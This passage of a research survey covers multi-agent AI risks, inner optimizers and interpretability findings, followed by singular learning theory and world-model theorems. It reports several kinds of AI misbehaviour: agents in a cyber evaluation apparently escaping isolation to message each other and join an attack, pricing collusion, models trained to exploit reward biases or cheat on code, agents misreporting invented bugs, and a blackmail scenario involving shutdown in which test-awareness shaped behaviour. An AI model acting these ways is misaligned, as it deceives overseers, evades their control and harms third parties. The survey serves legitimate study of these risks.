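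*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), by Allan Dafoe and seven colleagues, discusses four things systems would need in order to do better: understanding other agents, communicating with them, making commitments, and building institutions such as rules and reputations. Each could help the two firms. For instance, if each system could bind itself to cooperate if the other did the same, both firms would get 2. But the ability to make commitments also makes threats credible, as in the second row of the bargaining table, and Dafoe and his colleagues acknowledge that the skills used to cooperate can also be used to coerce.

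In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), Lewis Hammond and colleagues divide the failures into three types. Miscoordination occurs when agents with compatible goals fail to act together, like the two drivers who block each other. Conflict occurs when agents with different goals fail to cooperate, like the two firms. Collusion occurs when agents cooperate in a way that harms somebody else, as when pricing systems keep prices high at customers' expense.

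Harm can also come from a small fault that many agents share. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Gagan Bansal and colleagues at Microsoft simulated a market in which language-model agents bought and sold on behalf of customers and businesses. All the models they tested strongly favoured the first offer, which made responding quickly 10 to 30 times as advantageous as making a good offer. For one customer this might mean a slightly worse purchase, but if every customer's agent does the same, businesses have little reason to improve what they sell and a strong reason to answer first. The market was simulated and the models date from 2025, so the size of the effect may not carry over to later systems.

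In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents exchanged messages during a cyber evaluation in July and that many of them joined an attack on the company Hugging Face. The theory of Meulemans and colleagues suggests how agents might cooperate even without messages. The researchers expect instances of the same base model to resemble each other, and their agents treat this resemblance as evidence about what others will do. This helps the twins in the prisoner's dilemma. But if a developer uses one instance to check another's work, the checker might treat its own choice to overlook a fault as evidence that other instances will overlook its faults.

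## What has been found inside trained networks?

A developer who does not want to rely on one model to check another could look inside the network instead. Demski and Garrabrant list this task under subsystem alignment as a single word, "transparency", and do not discuss it. They do discuss inner optimizers, or mesa-optimizers, under the same heading. The list therefore has a clear place for the danger that training might produce an optimizer, but not for the problem of finding out what training has produced.

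In rough terms, Demski and Garrabrant expect that an inner optimizer's objective will tend to resemble a good rule of thumb, easier to pursue than the original objective and generally different from it. The inner objective must have helped in the cases that the search checked, but the inner optimizer also has to simplify the problem, since repeating the same search would be pointless. A search for something that makes pizza, for example, might produce something that enjoys kneading dough.

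### Why testing is a poor substitute for reading

In the section on treacherous turns that they added in 2020, Demski and Garrabrant explain why it is hard to trust such a program after only testing it. They imagine that we want a program that always prints 1, and that printing 0 even once would be a catastrophe. They think we could easily ensure this if we could examine the code. But the products of machine learning are difficult to analyse, so they suppose "that we can't understand code at all" and can only run the program and watch what it does.

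A program that has printed 1 a million times may still contain an instruction to print 0 next. Short programs have less room for such exceptions, so the question is how long we would have to watch a program of length $L$. Let $W_p$ be the time that program $p$ takes to print its first 0, with $W_p=\infty$ if it never does. The longest finite time for any program of that length is

$$BB(L)=\max\{W_p : p \text{ has length } L \text{ and } W_p<\infty\}.$$

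If a program of length $L$ has run for longer than $BB(L)$ without printing 0, it never will. However, $BB$ is a form of the Busy Beaver function, which grows faster than any function a computer can calculate. If a computer could calculate an upper limit on $BB(L)$, it could decide whether any program ever prints 0 by running it for that long, but Alan Turing's work in 1936 implies that no computer can decide this for every program. The standard version gives the longest time that a Turing machine (a simple idealised computer) of a given size can run before it stops. For machines with two symbols, this is 107 steps with four internal states and 47,176,870 with five. With six states, the number is far too large to write out.

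The average case is hardly better than the worst. Suppose that every program of length $L$ except the worst one reveals itself quickly. The average time is then about $BB(L)$ divided by the number of programs of that length, and that number grows exponentially with $L$. Exponentials are computable, so the quotient still outgrows every computable function. Limiting running time does not remove the problem either, because a slightly longer program can run much longer before it prints 0.

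A trained network is more restricted than an arbitrary program, since it has a fixed size and usually does a limited amount of computation for each output. But it can receive far more inputs than anyone could test, so an exception can still go unnoticed. Reading the code also helps less than Demski and Garrabrant suggest, because Turing's result applies to readers too. For example, a program could go through the even numbers from 4 upwards, printing 1 for each that is the sum of two primes and 0 for each that is not. This program is easy to understand, but mathematicians do not know whether it will ever print 0. Still, reading the code reveals the condition for printing 0, which nobody could learn by watching a long row of 1s.

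A network is much harder to read than this. It consists of millions or billions of numbers, called weights, and for each input it calculates further numbers, called activations, in a series of layers. Researchers study the activations in two main ways. A probe is a simple formula, fitted to examples, to predict some fact from the activations. If it succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it. In an intervention, researchers change the activations while the network is running to test whether they affect what it does.

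### Beliefs about a hidden process

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) ask what a network must keep track of to predict well. They trained small transformers, the kind of network behind language models, on sequences from a hidden Markov model. This is a process that moves at random between hidden states and emits a symbol at each step. An observer who sees only the symbols predicts best by keeping a probability for each hidden state and updating these probabilities with Bayes' rule.

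For example, suppose there are two hidden states, and the process stays in its present state with probability 0.9 at each step. It emits "1" with probability 0.8 in the first state and 0.2 in the second, and otherwise emits "0". An observer who starts with even odds and sees two 1s in a row updates as follows:

1. After the first "1", the probability of the first state is $\frac{0.5\times0.8}{0.5\times0.8+0.5\times0.2}=0.80$.
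2. The process may then switch states, so before the next symbol the probability is $0.80\times0.9+0.20\times0.1=0.74$.
3. After the second "1", it is $\frac{0.74\times0.8}{0.74\times0.8+0.26\times0.2}\approx0.92$.

If the second symbol had been "0", the probability would have fallen to about 0.42. Seeing "0" and then "1" gives about 0.58, so the order of the symbols matters as well as their counts.

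Shai and colleagues combine the observation and the possible switch into one step. Let $\eta$ be the row of probabilities for the hidden states, and let $T^{(x)}$ be a table whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the probability that a process in state $i$ emits $x$ and moves to state $j$. The new belief is

$$\eta'=\frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf 1},$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the example, this rule takes the observer from 0.5 straight to 0.74.

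A belief about three hidden states can be drawn as a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. For one process with three hidden states, called Mess3, an ideal observer's possible beliefs form a fractal, a pattern with fine detail at every scale. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on Mess3 and fitted a linear map from the 64 activations in its final layer to the ideal observer's beliefs. The mapped activations formed nearly the same fractal. The result held when they fitted the map to only 20% of the data and checked it on the rest. When they shuffled which belief went with which input, the pattern collapsed to a point in the middle of the triangle.

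The network might have stored only its predictions for the next symbol. The two-state example cannot rule this out, because each belief in it leads to a different prediction. Different beliefs can lead to the same prediction in a sequence that keeps repeating a 0, a 1 and a random digit. An observer who starts watching at an unknown point thinks that 0 and 1 are equally likely to come next. After seeing a 0 and then a 1, the observer still thinks so, because the random digit must be next, but now also knows that a 0 will follow it.

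To separate beliefs from predictions, Shai and colleagues used a process with 36 distinct beliefs, many of which give the same next-symbol prediction. The distances between the network's representations of these beliefs closely matched the distances between the ideal observer's beliefs, with an $R^2$ of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. For distances between next-symbol predictions, the $R^2$ was only 0.31. The network therefore represented more about the future than it was directly trained to predict. They found this structure by combining activations from all the layers, since the last layer can discard distinctions that do not affect the next symbol.

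These correlational results show that the beliefs can be recovered from the activations, but not that the network's predictions depend on them. The researchers also knew the hidden process in advance, whereas nobody knows the process that produces human writing. Still, these beliefs match the process that generated the data, unlike the beliefs that Biehl and Virgo's test allows an observer to read into a machine. The beliefs don't show whether the network has an objective, because an ideal forecaster of these sequences doesn't need to prefer one outcome to another.

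### Look-ahead in a chess network

Evidence of planning bears more directly on the fear of inner optimizers, because a plan concerns a system's own future actions. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela Chess Zero, then the strongest neural chess engine. The complete engine searches through possible continuations, but they removed this search and studied the network alone. The network receives one position and gives a probability for each legal move. Without search, it still has a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. They tested whether it looks ahead to future moves or relies entirely on patterns in the present position.

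They started with 900,000 puzzles and kept the 22,500 that the network solves but a weaker version does not. In one of these, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. The network keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares. If it looks ahead, the activations for h4 should affect whether it moves the knight to g6. Jenner and colleagues tested this in three steps:

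1. They made a small change to the position, such as adding or removing a piece, that greatly affected the network's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network.
2. They ran the network on both positions and copied the activations for one square in one layer from the altered run into the original run.
3. They measured how much less probable the correct first move became.

Replacing the tenth layer's activations for the square of the third move reduced the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, which would take a probability of 50% down to 13%. The most influential of the 61 squares with no special role in the puzzle had an average effect of only 0.55, which would take 50% down to about 37%.

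Jenner and colleagues also found a component that often carries information from the square of the third move back to the square of the first. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting a single number in this component to zero reduced the log odds by over 1.5, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18%. The network has about 1.5 million numbers of this kind. A probe identified the square of the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights.

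The evidence that the network uses information about future moves is strong, but it comes from puzzles chosen to require look-ahead. In 83% of them, Black's reply lands on the square White has just moved to, usually because White has sacrificed a piece. The results are weaker in the other puzzles. Jenner and colleagues also followed a single line of play and did not test whether the network searches, by which they mean comparing alternative lines. The network had learned from the results of an earlier model's search, so its training favored imitating search.

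*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. It also finds evidence that the network considers several possible move sequences, though its look-ahead varies greatly with the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the earlier analyses on what it calls forgotten puzzles and concludes that look-ahead works normally in them but learned priors override it. If so, finding a good plan inside a network isn't enough to predict that the network will follow it.

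### Planned routes in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player cannot pull a box, so one careless push can make the level impossible. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that had learned the game from rewards, without being given a model of how the game works or a procedure for searching through moves. They count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts.

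They first trained probes to predict, from the agent's activations for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto that square, if it ever would, and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. These probes did far better than probes given only the board. Their predictions, drawn on the board as arrows, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

The routes also changed in ways that suggest a search. Several grew at once, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. In some levels, the agent at first seemed to plan a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for its first five steps, its plans became more accurate with the extra computation. Agents from early in training gained little from such a pause, and began to benefit reliably only once the probes could decode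 their plans well.

To test whether the plans affect behaviour, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction to those at the start of the long route. They counted an intervention as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they added patterns from probes with random weights.

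| Layer changed | Agent takes its longer route | With random patterns | Agent pushes a box the longer way | With random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random patterns succeeded surprisingly often, and their results varied widely between sets. The probes' patterns still did much better in every case except the first layer's box pushes, where the advantage was smaller. Of the systems discussed here, this agent comes closest to what Demski and Garrabrant mean by an optimizer, because it seems to do substantial work to find a good plan. The evidence is weakest for evaluation, which Bush and colleagues infer from how plans change. Finding a quantity inside the network that rated the plans would be more convincing.

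The interventions changed the agent's route, but it still put every box on a target, so its aim appeared unchanged. We would expect this from an agent that wants to solve the level and can do so in different ways. But an agent that had only learned to join boxes to targets by connected routes might also do this, without representing a solved level as good.

### Words that a language model has not yet written

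In 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that a language model can choose a rhyme before it writes the line that ends with it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) revisits this case with a tool called the Jacobian lens, which lists words that the model's activations tend to make it say, immediately or later.

To build the lens, they ask how a small change to the activations $h_{\ell,t}$, in layer $\ell$ at position $t$ in a text, would change the final layer's activations at that position and every later one. They average the answers over many positions in a thousand texts:

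$$J_\ell=\mathbb E\!\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad t'\ge t.$$

Gurnee and colleagues then multiply the activations in layer $\ell$ by $J_\ell$ and apply the step the model normally uses to turn its final activations into word scores. Averaging over many texts removes effects specific to one context. The lens also gives each word its own direction among the activations. To intervene, they swap the amounts of two such directions and leave everything else unchanged.

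Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the line "The soldier marched into the night". At the start of the second line, the lens showed "fight", and the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." When they replaced "fight" with "light", the line ended in "morning light" instead. The word before the rhyme also changed, from "coming" to "morning", so the planned ending had influenced the model's choice of the word leading up to it.

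This is one couplet, but Gurnee and colleagues also tested the method on 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step. When asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the model answers 8, and the lens shows "spider" although the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. Replacing "spider" with "ant" changes the answer to 6. Such swaps produced the intended answer in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. To check whether the direction for "spider" worked only because it already contained some of the direction for "8", they also swapped the answers directly. Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect in earlier layers than swaps of the answer, so the model had apparently used the concept before it reached the answer.

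### How close are these findings to an objective?

Several objectives can lead to the same plan, so finding a plan inside a network does not reveal its objective. To identify the objective, researchers would have to find what makes the network favour one plan over another, and show that changing it redirects the network in many different situations. Neither the interventions in chess and Sokoban nor the swaps of rhymes and intermediate concepts do this.

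Gurnee and colleagues come closer by studying a model whose objective they already knew. Marks and colleagues had trained it to believe that the systems that score AI answers have certain biases, such as favoring chocolate in recipes, and to satisfy these biases without telling the user. At the start of the model's answers, the lens's top 25 words included "reward" and "bias". These words appeared even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?", but never in a comparison model without the hidden objective.

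The two words would be a useful clue for an auditor, but they do not state an objective. The model had learned both a belief about biased rewards and a disposition to exploit them, and the belief alone might produce the same words. The researchers also knew which words to look for. Someone who didn't would have had to notice them among more ordinary ones such as "assistant" and "bot".

A second model shows why the difference matters. Researchers had first trained it on invented documents about ways to cheat in programming tasks, then rewarded it in programming environments where it learned to cheat. Gurnee and colleagues asked it for ordinary code and made its answer begin with "I". The lens showed words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud". These words were already common after the training on documents, before any rewards for programming. They became more common when the model learned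 to cheat, so they may partly reflect its disposition, but training on documents about cheating was enough to produce them.

A training experiment gives better evidence that such representations can guide behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues trained Haiku 4.5 to write about ethical principles if somebody interrupted a task and asked it to reflect. They then tested it, without asking it to reflect, in 27 cases where an agent had invented a software bug and had to report its progress. Training lowered the average dishonesty score from 0.25 to 0.07, where 0 means openly admitting the invention and 1 means presenting the bug as real. Removing the directions for 176 words related to ethics and reflection raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but left the original model at 0.25. The training had evidently created representations that made the model more honest, and removing them undid most of the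 improvement. In a second test, on hidden instructions to deceive, removal reversed only part of the gain. The researchers had deliberately trained these principles into the model, so the experiment does not show that they could discover an unknown objective.

The lens can also show whether a model behaves well because it thinks it is being tested, which is relevant to the treacherous turn. In one simulated scenario, Sonnet 4.5 learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. In 180 runs it never attempted blackmail, and in 71% of them it wrote that the scenario was a test. After Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional", the model called the scenario a test in only 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. Recognising the test had therefore contributed to its good behaviour. But the model still usually refused on ethical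 grounds, and the experiment does not show that it behaved well in order to survive its training.

A model could have a hidden objective even if the lens shows nothing suspicious. The directions that the lens identifies account for at most 10% of the variation in the model's activations, and some behaviour does not depend on them. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a Spanish passage along with a question or instruction, and replaced "Spanish" with "French" only in the activations for the words of the question or instruction. The model named a French author when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but still wrote in Spanish when asked to continue the passage. They acknowledge that a well-practised harmful behaviour might bypass the lens in the same way. Using the lens is like reading only some of the code of the program that must never print 0, which could reveal an instruction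 to print 0 but could not show that there is none.

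## Can theory predict what structure training will produce?

Demski and Garrabrant describe inner optimizers as the product of a search that keeps whichever candidate scores best. When that search is neural network training, many settings of the weights usually score equally well, so the score alone does not determine what training produces. Singular learning theory is an attempt to explain which of these solutions a learner will reach. A separate group of theorems, mostly from Google DeepMind, concerns what a sufficiently competent system must have learned, however it was trained. Both approaches start from a system that learns or performs well, whereas most work on the 2018 list starts from an ideal reasoner.

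### Many settings, one function

A network with two weights, $a$ and $b$, might multiply its input by $a$ and then by $b$. If the right answer is always six times the input, any two weights whose product is 6 are perfect, such as 2 and 3 or 1 and 6. Larger networks have more ways to change the weights without changing the output. One is to swap two units along with all their connections. Another is to alter the weights that feed a unit whose output the rest of the network doesn't use.

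Classical statistics mostly assumes that different settings of a model make different predictions. Models that violate this assumption are singular, and the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed a theory of how they learn. Its central quantity is the learning coefficient, $\lambda$. To define it for a particular solution, let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of nearby settings whose loss, or average error, is within $\epsilon$ of the solution's own. As $\epsilon$ shrinks towards zero,

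$$V(\epsilon)\approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\,(\log 1/\epsilon)^{m-1},$$

where $c$ is a constant and $m$ is a whole number that equals 1 in simple cases. A low coefficient means that the volume shrinks slowly, because many nearby settings are almost as good. For two weights, the loss near its minimum might have one of these shapes:

| Excess loss | Settings with excess loss below $\epsilon$ | $\lambda$ | Shrinkage when $\epsilon$ falls by a factor of 100 |
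|---|---|---|---|
| $a^2+b^2$ | A disc of area $\pi\epsilon$ | 1 | 100 times |
| $a^2$ | A strip of width $2\epsilon^{1/2}$ | 1/2 | 10 times |
| $a^4$ | A strip of width $2\epsilon^{1/4}$ | 1/4 | About 3 times |

Each weight that the data determine in the ordinary way adds 1/2 to the coefficient, so a model with $d$ such weights has $\lambda=d/2$. The network that multiplies by six has two weights, but its coefficient is only 1/2 because the data determine only their product. Counting the directions in which the loss has no curvature isn't enough to find the coefficient, because a loss like $a^4$ has no curvature at its minimum but still rises on either side.

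*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) notes that the coefficient stays the same under any smooth, reversible change in how one describes the weights. Two observers whose descriptions of a network differ only in this way will therefore agree on its coefficient, as long as they use the same data and measure of loss. This avoids a difficulty with tests for boundaries and goals, whose results can depend on how the observer describes the system.

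### Accuracy against simplicity

Suppose that a Bayesian learner treats every setting of the weights as a hypothesis and sees $n$ examples. The free energy of a solution is the negative logarithm of the total weight that the learner gives to settings near it, so a lower free energy means a more probable solution. If the solution has loss $L$, Watanabe's formula for its free energy is approximately

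$$F = nL+\lambda\log n.$$

The second term comes from the volume of nearby settings. After $n$ examples, an extra loss of $\epsilon$ multiplies a setting's probability by $e^{-n\epsilon}$. Settings that are worse by much more than $1/n$ therefore contribute little, and the rest have a volume of about $(1/n)^\lambda$. The negative logarithm of this volume is $\lambda\log n$.

For example, suppose that one solution has a loss of 0.10 and a coefficient of 2, while another has a loss of 0.09 and a coefficient of 10. With natural logarithms, their free energies are:

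| Samples | Simpler solution | More accurate solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 113.8 | 159.1 |
| 5,000 | 517.0 | 535.2 |
| 7,100 | 727.7 | 727.7 |
| 10,000 | 1,018.4 | 992.1 |

The learner gives more probability to the simpler solution up to about 7,100 samples and to the more accurate one after that. The change is fairly abrupt. The odds are about 20 to 1 in favour of the simpler solution at 6,750 samples and 20 to 1 against it by 7,430. The formula omits smaller terms, including one for the learner's initial probabilities, so the exact crossing point is not reliable. If these terms favoured the simpler solution by 5 units, the change would come about 560 samples later.

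Such a learner would therefore tend to progress in stages, replacing a simple solution with a more complicated and more accurate one. Researchers have looked for similar stages in real training.

### Stages in the training of small networks

Nobody can calculate the coefficient of a language model exactly, so researchers estimate it. They start from the trained weights $w^*$ and let them wander at random, with a preference for low loss and a pull back towards the start. They then compare the average loss during this walk with the loss at the start:

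$$\hat\lambda=n\beta\,\big(\text{average loss}-\text{loss at }w^*\big).$$

$\beta$ controls how strongly the walk is biased towards low loss. In a valley shaped like $a^2$, the average loss along the walk is $1/(2n\beta)$ above the valley floor, however steep the sides are, so the estimate is 1/2, which is correct. This calculation ignores the pull, which must be strong enough to keep the walk out of neighbouring valleys but weak enough to let it explore its own.

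Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tracked this estimate while training two small transformers. One was a two-layer language model with about 3 million weights. The other, with about 50,000 weights, was given several input-output pairs generated by a hidden linear rule and had to predict the last output. The researchers divided training at the points where the estimate briefly levelled off, then looked for changes in each network's behaviour and internal structure.

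| Stage | Language model | Regression model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Predicts each token from the previous one (to step 900) | Makes the best guess that ignores the examples (to step 1,000) |
| 2 | Learns common short phrases and uses word position (to step 6,500) | Learns to use the examples in its input (to step 40,000) |
| 3 | Forms the first part of an induction circuit (to step 8,500) | Gets worse with unusually large inputs (to step 126,000) |
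| 4 | Completes the circuit (to step 17,000) | Continues to get worse with such inputs (to step 320,000) |
| 5 | No significant change found | No significant change found |

An induction circuit lets a model continue a pattern it has already seen in the same text. If "Emmy Model" appeared earlier and the text now reads "Emmy", the circuit makes "Model" a likely next word. One part of the circuit records the token before each position, and another uses these records to find what followed the current token last time.

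Four of the five stages in each network therefore coincided with changes the researchers could interpret. Training from other random starting points gave similar divisions. Simpler measures of the curvature of the loss did not show clear boundaries in the regression model. The match is weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance, because Hoogland and colleagues searched for changes after they had drawn the boundaries. The curve showed when changes occurred but did not identify them, and the researchers recognised the induction circuit because earlier work had described it. They also found that the circuit's parts had begun to work together during the second stage, before the model's outputs or attention patterns showed this.

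The coefficient fell while the language model was forming the first part of its circuit and during the third and fourth stages of the regression model. In the usual example of a Bayesian transition, like the one above, the coefficient rises. A fall at constant loss would also lower the free energy, but Hoogland and colleagues say that a full theoretical account of these stages is an open problem. In the regression model, many weights in one component went to zero, which they suspect made the output insensitive to many other weights and so contributed to the fall.

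### How far does this scale?

Researchers have tracked the same coefficient in networks that learn to sort lists, as in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025), and have used refined versions of it to distinguish the roles of different parts of a language model. According to *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026), they have also applied the coefficient and related methods to language models with up to 6.9 billion weights and to a 9-billion-weight reward model, a network that scores answers. The reward model is about 3,000 times the size of Hoogland and colleagues' language model.

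It is harder to know what the estimates mean at this size. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* identifies three gaps in the earlier work on large models:

- The researchers had no mechanism that somebody had identified independently, as others had identified the induction circuit, against which to check the estimates.
- They had no standard for how far the random walk should move the weights.
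- They had not separated the estimate from Fisher information, an older measure of how important each weight is to a model's predictions.

The last gap matters most for the theory. If the estimates in large models reflect only what Fisher information already measures, they are not evidence that singular learning theory adds anything.

Exact results cover much simpler networks. *From Global to Local* (2025) tests estimation methods on networks whose true coefficient theorists can calculate, but a method that works there may still fail on a language model. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) proves only upper bounds for some solutions of three-layer networks. Determining whether training favours an inner optimizer over a set of good rules of thumb would require the coefficients of both, which nobody can currently derive from a description of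 the two algorithms.

### Does gradient descent behave like a Bayesian learner?

One objection is that engineers do not train networks by Bayesian updating. A Bayesian learner considers every setting of the weights at once and can shift its confidence from one solution to a distant one. Stochastic gradient descent follows a single path from a random start and may never reach the solution with the lowest free energy. Also, the $n$ in the formula is the number of examples, whereas Hoogland and colleagues plotted their curves against training steps.

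People who work on the theory concede much of this. Hoogland and colleagues write that the general connection between the two kinds of learning "remains to be understood". *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes the theory as verified for Bayesian learning in small models and only "conjecturally related" to stages in ordinary training. A further reason for caution is that, in the simple networks Ziyin and Chuang studied, gradient descent found solutions with a special property that most of the best-fitting settings lack.

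Researchers respond by treating Bayesian learning as an idealised model of training. They use the theory to predict the stages of learning, then look for those stages in networks trained in the usual way, a method *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) states explicitly. Some of the evidence is encouraging. In 2023, Chen and colleagues studied small autoencoders, which are networks that compress their input and then reconstruct it. They found that Bayesian learning and gradient descent both switch suddenly between ways of encoding the data, and that the estimated coefficient changes suddenly when they do.

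Intervening on training is a stronger test of theory than watching it. *Patterning* (2026) reports speeding up or delaying the formation of the induction circuit by giving some training examples more weight, and using the learning coefficient to select which of two algorithms a network learns. These results are closer to predicting structure than a match between two curves is. But the method still relies on gradient descent finding the solutions that a Bayesian learner would favour, and a researcher has to know the candidate algorithms beforehand.

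### What must a robust agent know about causes?

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, avoid the question of how training works by assuming that it has succeeded. They ask what a system must have learned if it keeps making good decisions after its environment changes. Their main theorem makes these assumptions:

1. The agent makes one decision, which does not affect the parts of the environment that determine its payoff. A diagnosis, for example, does not change which disease a patient has.
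2. The best decision depends on what the environment is like, so no single rule is always right.
3. Whoever studies the agent knows the payoff for every outcome and knows which variables matter.
4. The agent learns what has changed and then decides optimally, for every possible mixture of local interventions. A local intervention fixes or alters one variable without reference to the others.

For almost all such problems, the agent's decisions then determine the complete causal model of everything that influences the payoff, including which variables cause which and how strongly, even for variables the agent cannot observe. The exceptions are finely tuned cases in which a variable has some effect but never changes the average payoff.

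The proof extracts the model by finding the points at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose that a doctor must decide whether to treat patients without seeing any test results. Treatment is worth 4 units if a patient has an infection and −1 if not, and withholding it is worth 0. We want to find out what the doctor's decisions imply about a preventive drug:

1. We tell the doctor that every patient has had the drug. If the probability of infection is now $p$, treatment is worth $4p-(1-p)=5p-1$ on average. The doctor treats, which shows only that $p$ is at least 0.2.
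2. We then describe a mixture. With probability $q$ the patient has simply had the drug, and otherwise we have also made sure that the patient has no infection. Treatment is now worth $q(5p-1)-(1-q)=5pq-1$.
3. We lower $q$ from 1 until the doctor stops treating. If this happens at $q=0.5$, then $p=0.4$.
4. We repeat the procedure for patients who have been kept from taking the drug. If the doctor now stops at $q=0.25$, the probability of infection without the drug is 0.8.

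We can therefore infer from the doctor's decisions that the drug halves the risk, although we asked only about treatment. Knowing that people who take the drug have fewer infections would not have been enough, because they might be healthier for other reasons.

If the agent is only nearly optimal, its decisions determine an approximate model. For small shortfalls in payoff, the model's error grows in proportion to the shortfall, and weak causal links may be undetectable. Richens and Everitt tested a version of the procedure on 1,000 randomly generated problems with two hidden variables to see how the error depends on the shortfall.

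The theorem also limits what training can achieve. Often the same data are compatible with $X$ causing $Y$ and with $Y$ causing $X$. If nothing in a system's training distinguishes the two, no training method can make the system robust to every change that depends on the difference. But the theorem does not show that training will produce a causal model when the data do distinguish them. It also applies only to agents that are robust to an enormous range of changes. Richens and Everitt expect that a less robust agent would still reveal part of the model. They also expect the theorem to extend to agents whose actions affect their environment, a case their first assumption excludes.

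### World-models in general agents

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that do act on their environment. These agents face new goals in one environment, rather than new environments. The environment has finitely many states, the agent can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities of moving between states never change. The agent sees the current state, chooses its actions without randomness, and accepts goals such as "reach the kitchen and then turn on the dishwasher". A goal's depth is the number of such steps it contains.

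They assume that for every goal up to depth $n$, the agent's chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best achievable chance. Let $P$ be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Anyone who can put goals to the agent and watch its choices can then calculate an estimate $\hat P$ with

$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

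With $\delta=0.1$ and $n=100$, the error for an event of probability 0.5 is at most about 0.075. For an event of probability 0.01, the bound is about 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself. An agent can therefore be competent in this sense without knowing much about rare events.

The method again looks for a switch. Imagine a robot with a button that opens a door on 30% of presses. We offer it a choice between two goals, each of which involves pressing the button 20 times:

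- Turn left first, and then have the door open at most $k$ times.
- Turn right first, and then have the door open more than $k$ times.

The robot's first turn shows which goal it is pursuing. An optimal robot turns right for every $k$ up to 5, because the probability of six or more openings is 58%. At $k=6$ it turns left, because the probability of six or fewer openings is 61%. The switch at 6 out of 20 gives an estimate of 0.3. A robot that may fall 30% short of the best possible success rate might switch one step earlier, which would give an estimate of 0.25.

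The theorem requires the agent to have long-term goals. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that cares only about its next state can be optimal without its choices revealing anything about these probabilities. Such an agent only needs to know which action is best, and never has to compare the chances that two long courses of action will succeed.

They also trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about any of them. The average error of the recovered model was still low, and fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ as agents learned to handle deeper goals. This suggests that the result does not depend on the strict assumption that agents are competent at every goal, though an environment with 20 states is a small test.

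The two theorems also show that adapting to changed environments takes more knowledge than pursuing new goals in one environment. An agent can plan perfectly in a fixed environment without knowing which of two simultaneous variables causes the other, but it needs to know this if somebody might intervene on one of them.

### Random choices and hidden states

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes two of the assumptions. Agents may choose at random, as long as $\delta$ is below 1/2. This method needs that limit because an agent that tosses a coin between two such goals always has at least half the best possible chance of success, yet its choices reveal nothing.

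He also shows that much simpler questions are enough for agents that do not randomise. In the door example, we could ask the robot to choose between the door opening on the next press and the door staying shut for several presses in a row. An optimal robot prefers three failures in a row, which have a probability of 34%, to one opening, but prefers one opening to four failures in a row, which have a probability of 24%. These two choices already place the door's probability of opening between about 0.28 and 0.32.

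The extension to environments that the agent cannot fully see is more puzzling. It applies even to a world in which every state looks the same, which Cifuentes calls "somewhat counterintuitive". The goals in the proof refer to the hidden states, and an agent can achieve them by moving at random until it succeeds. Only its first action, which commits it to one goal or the other, requires thought, and it may never find out that it has achieved its goal. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, it would not need to know the hidden states. The theorem may also fail if success counts for less the longer it takes. The result therefore gives little reason to think that agents with limited senses will usually learn what lies behind their observations.

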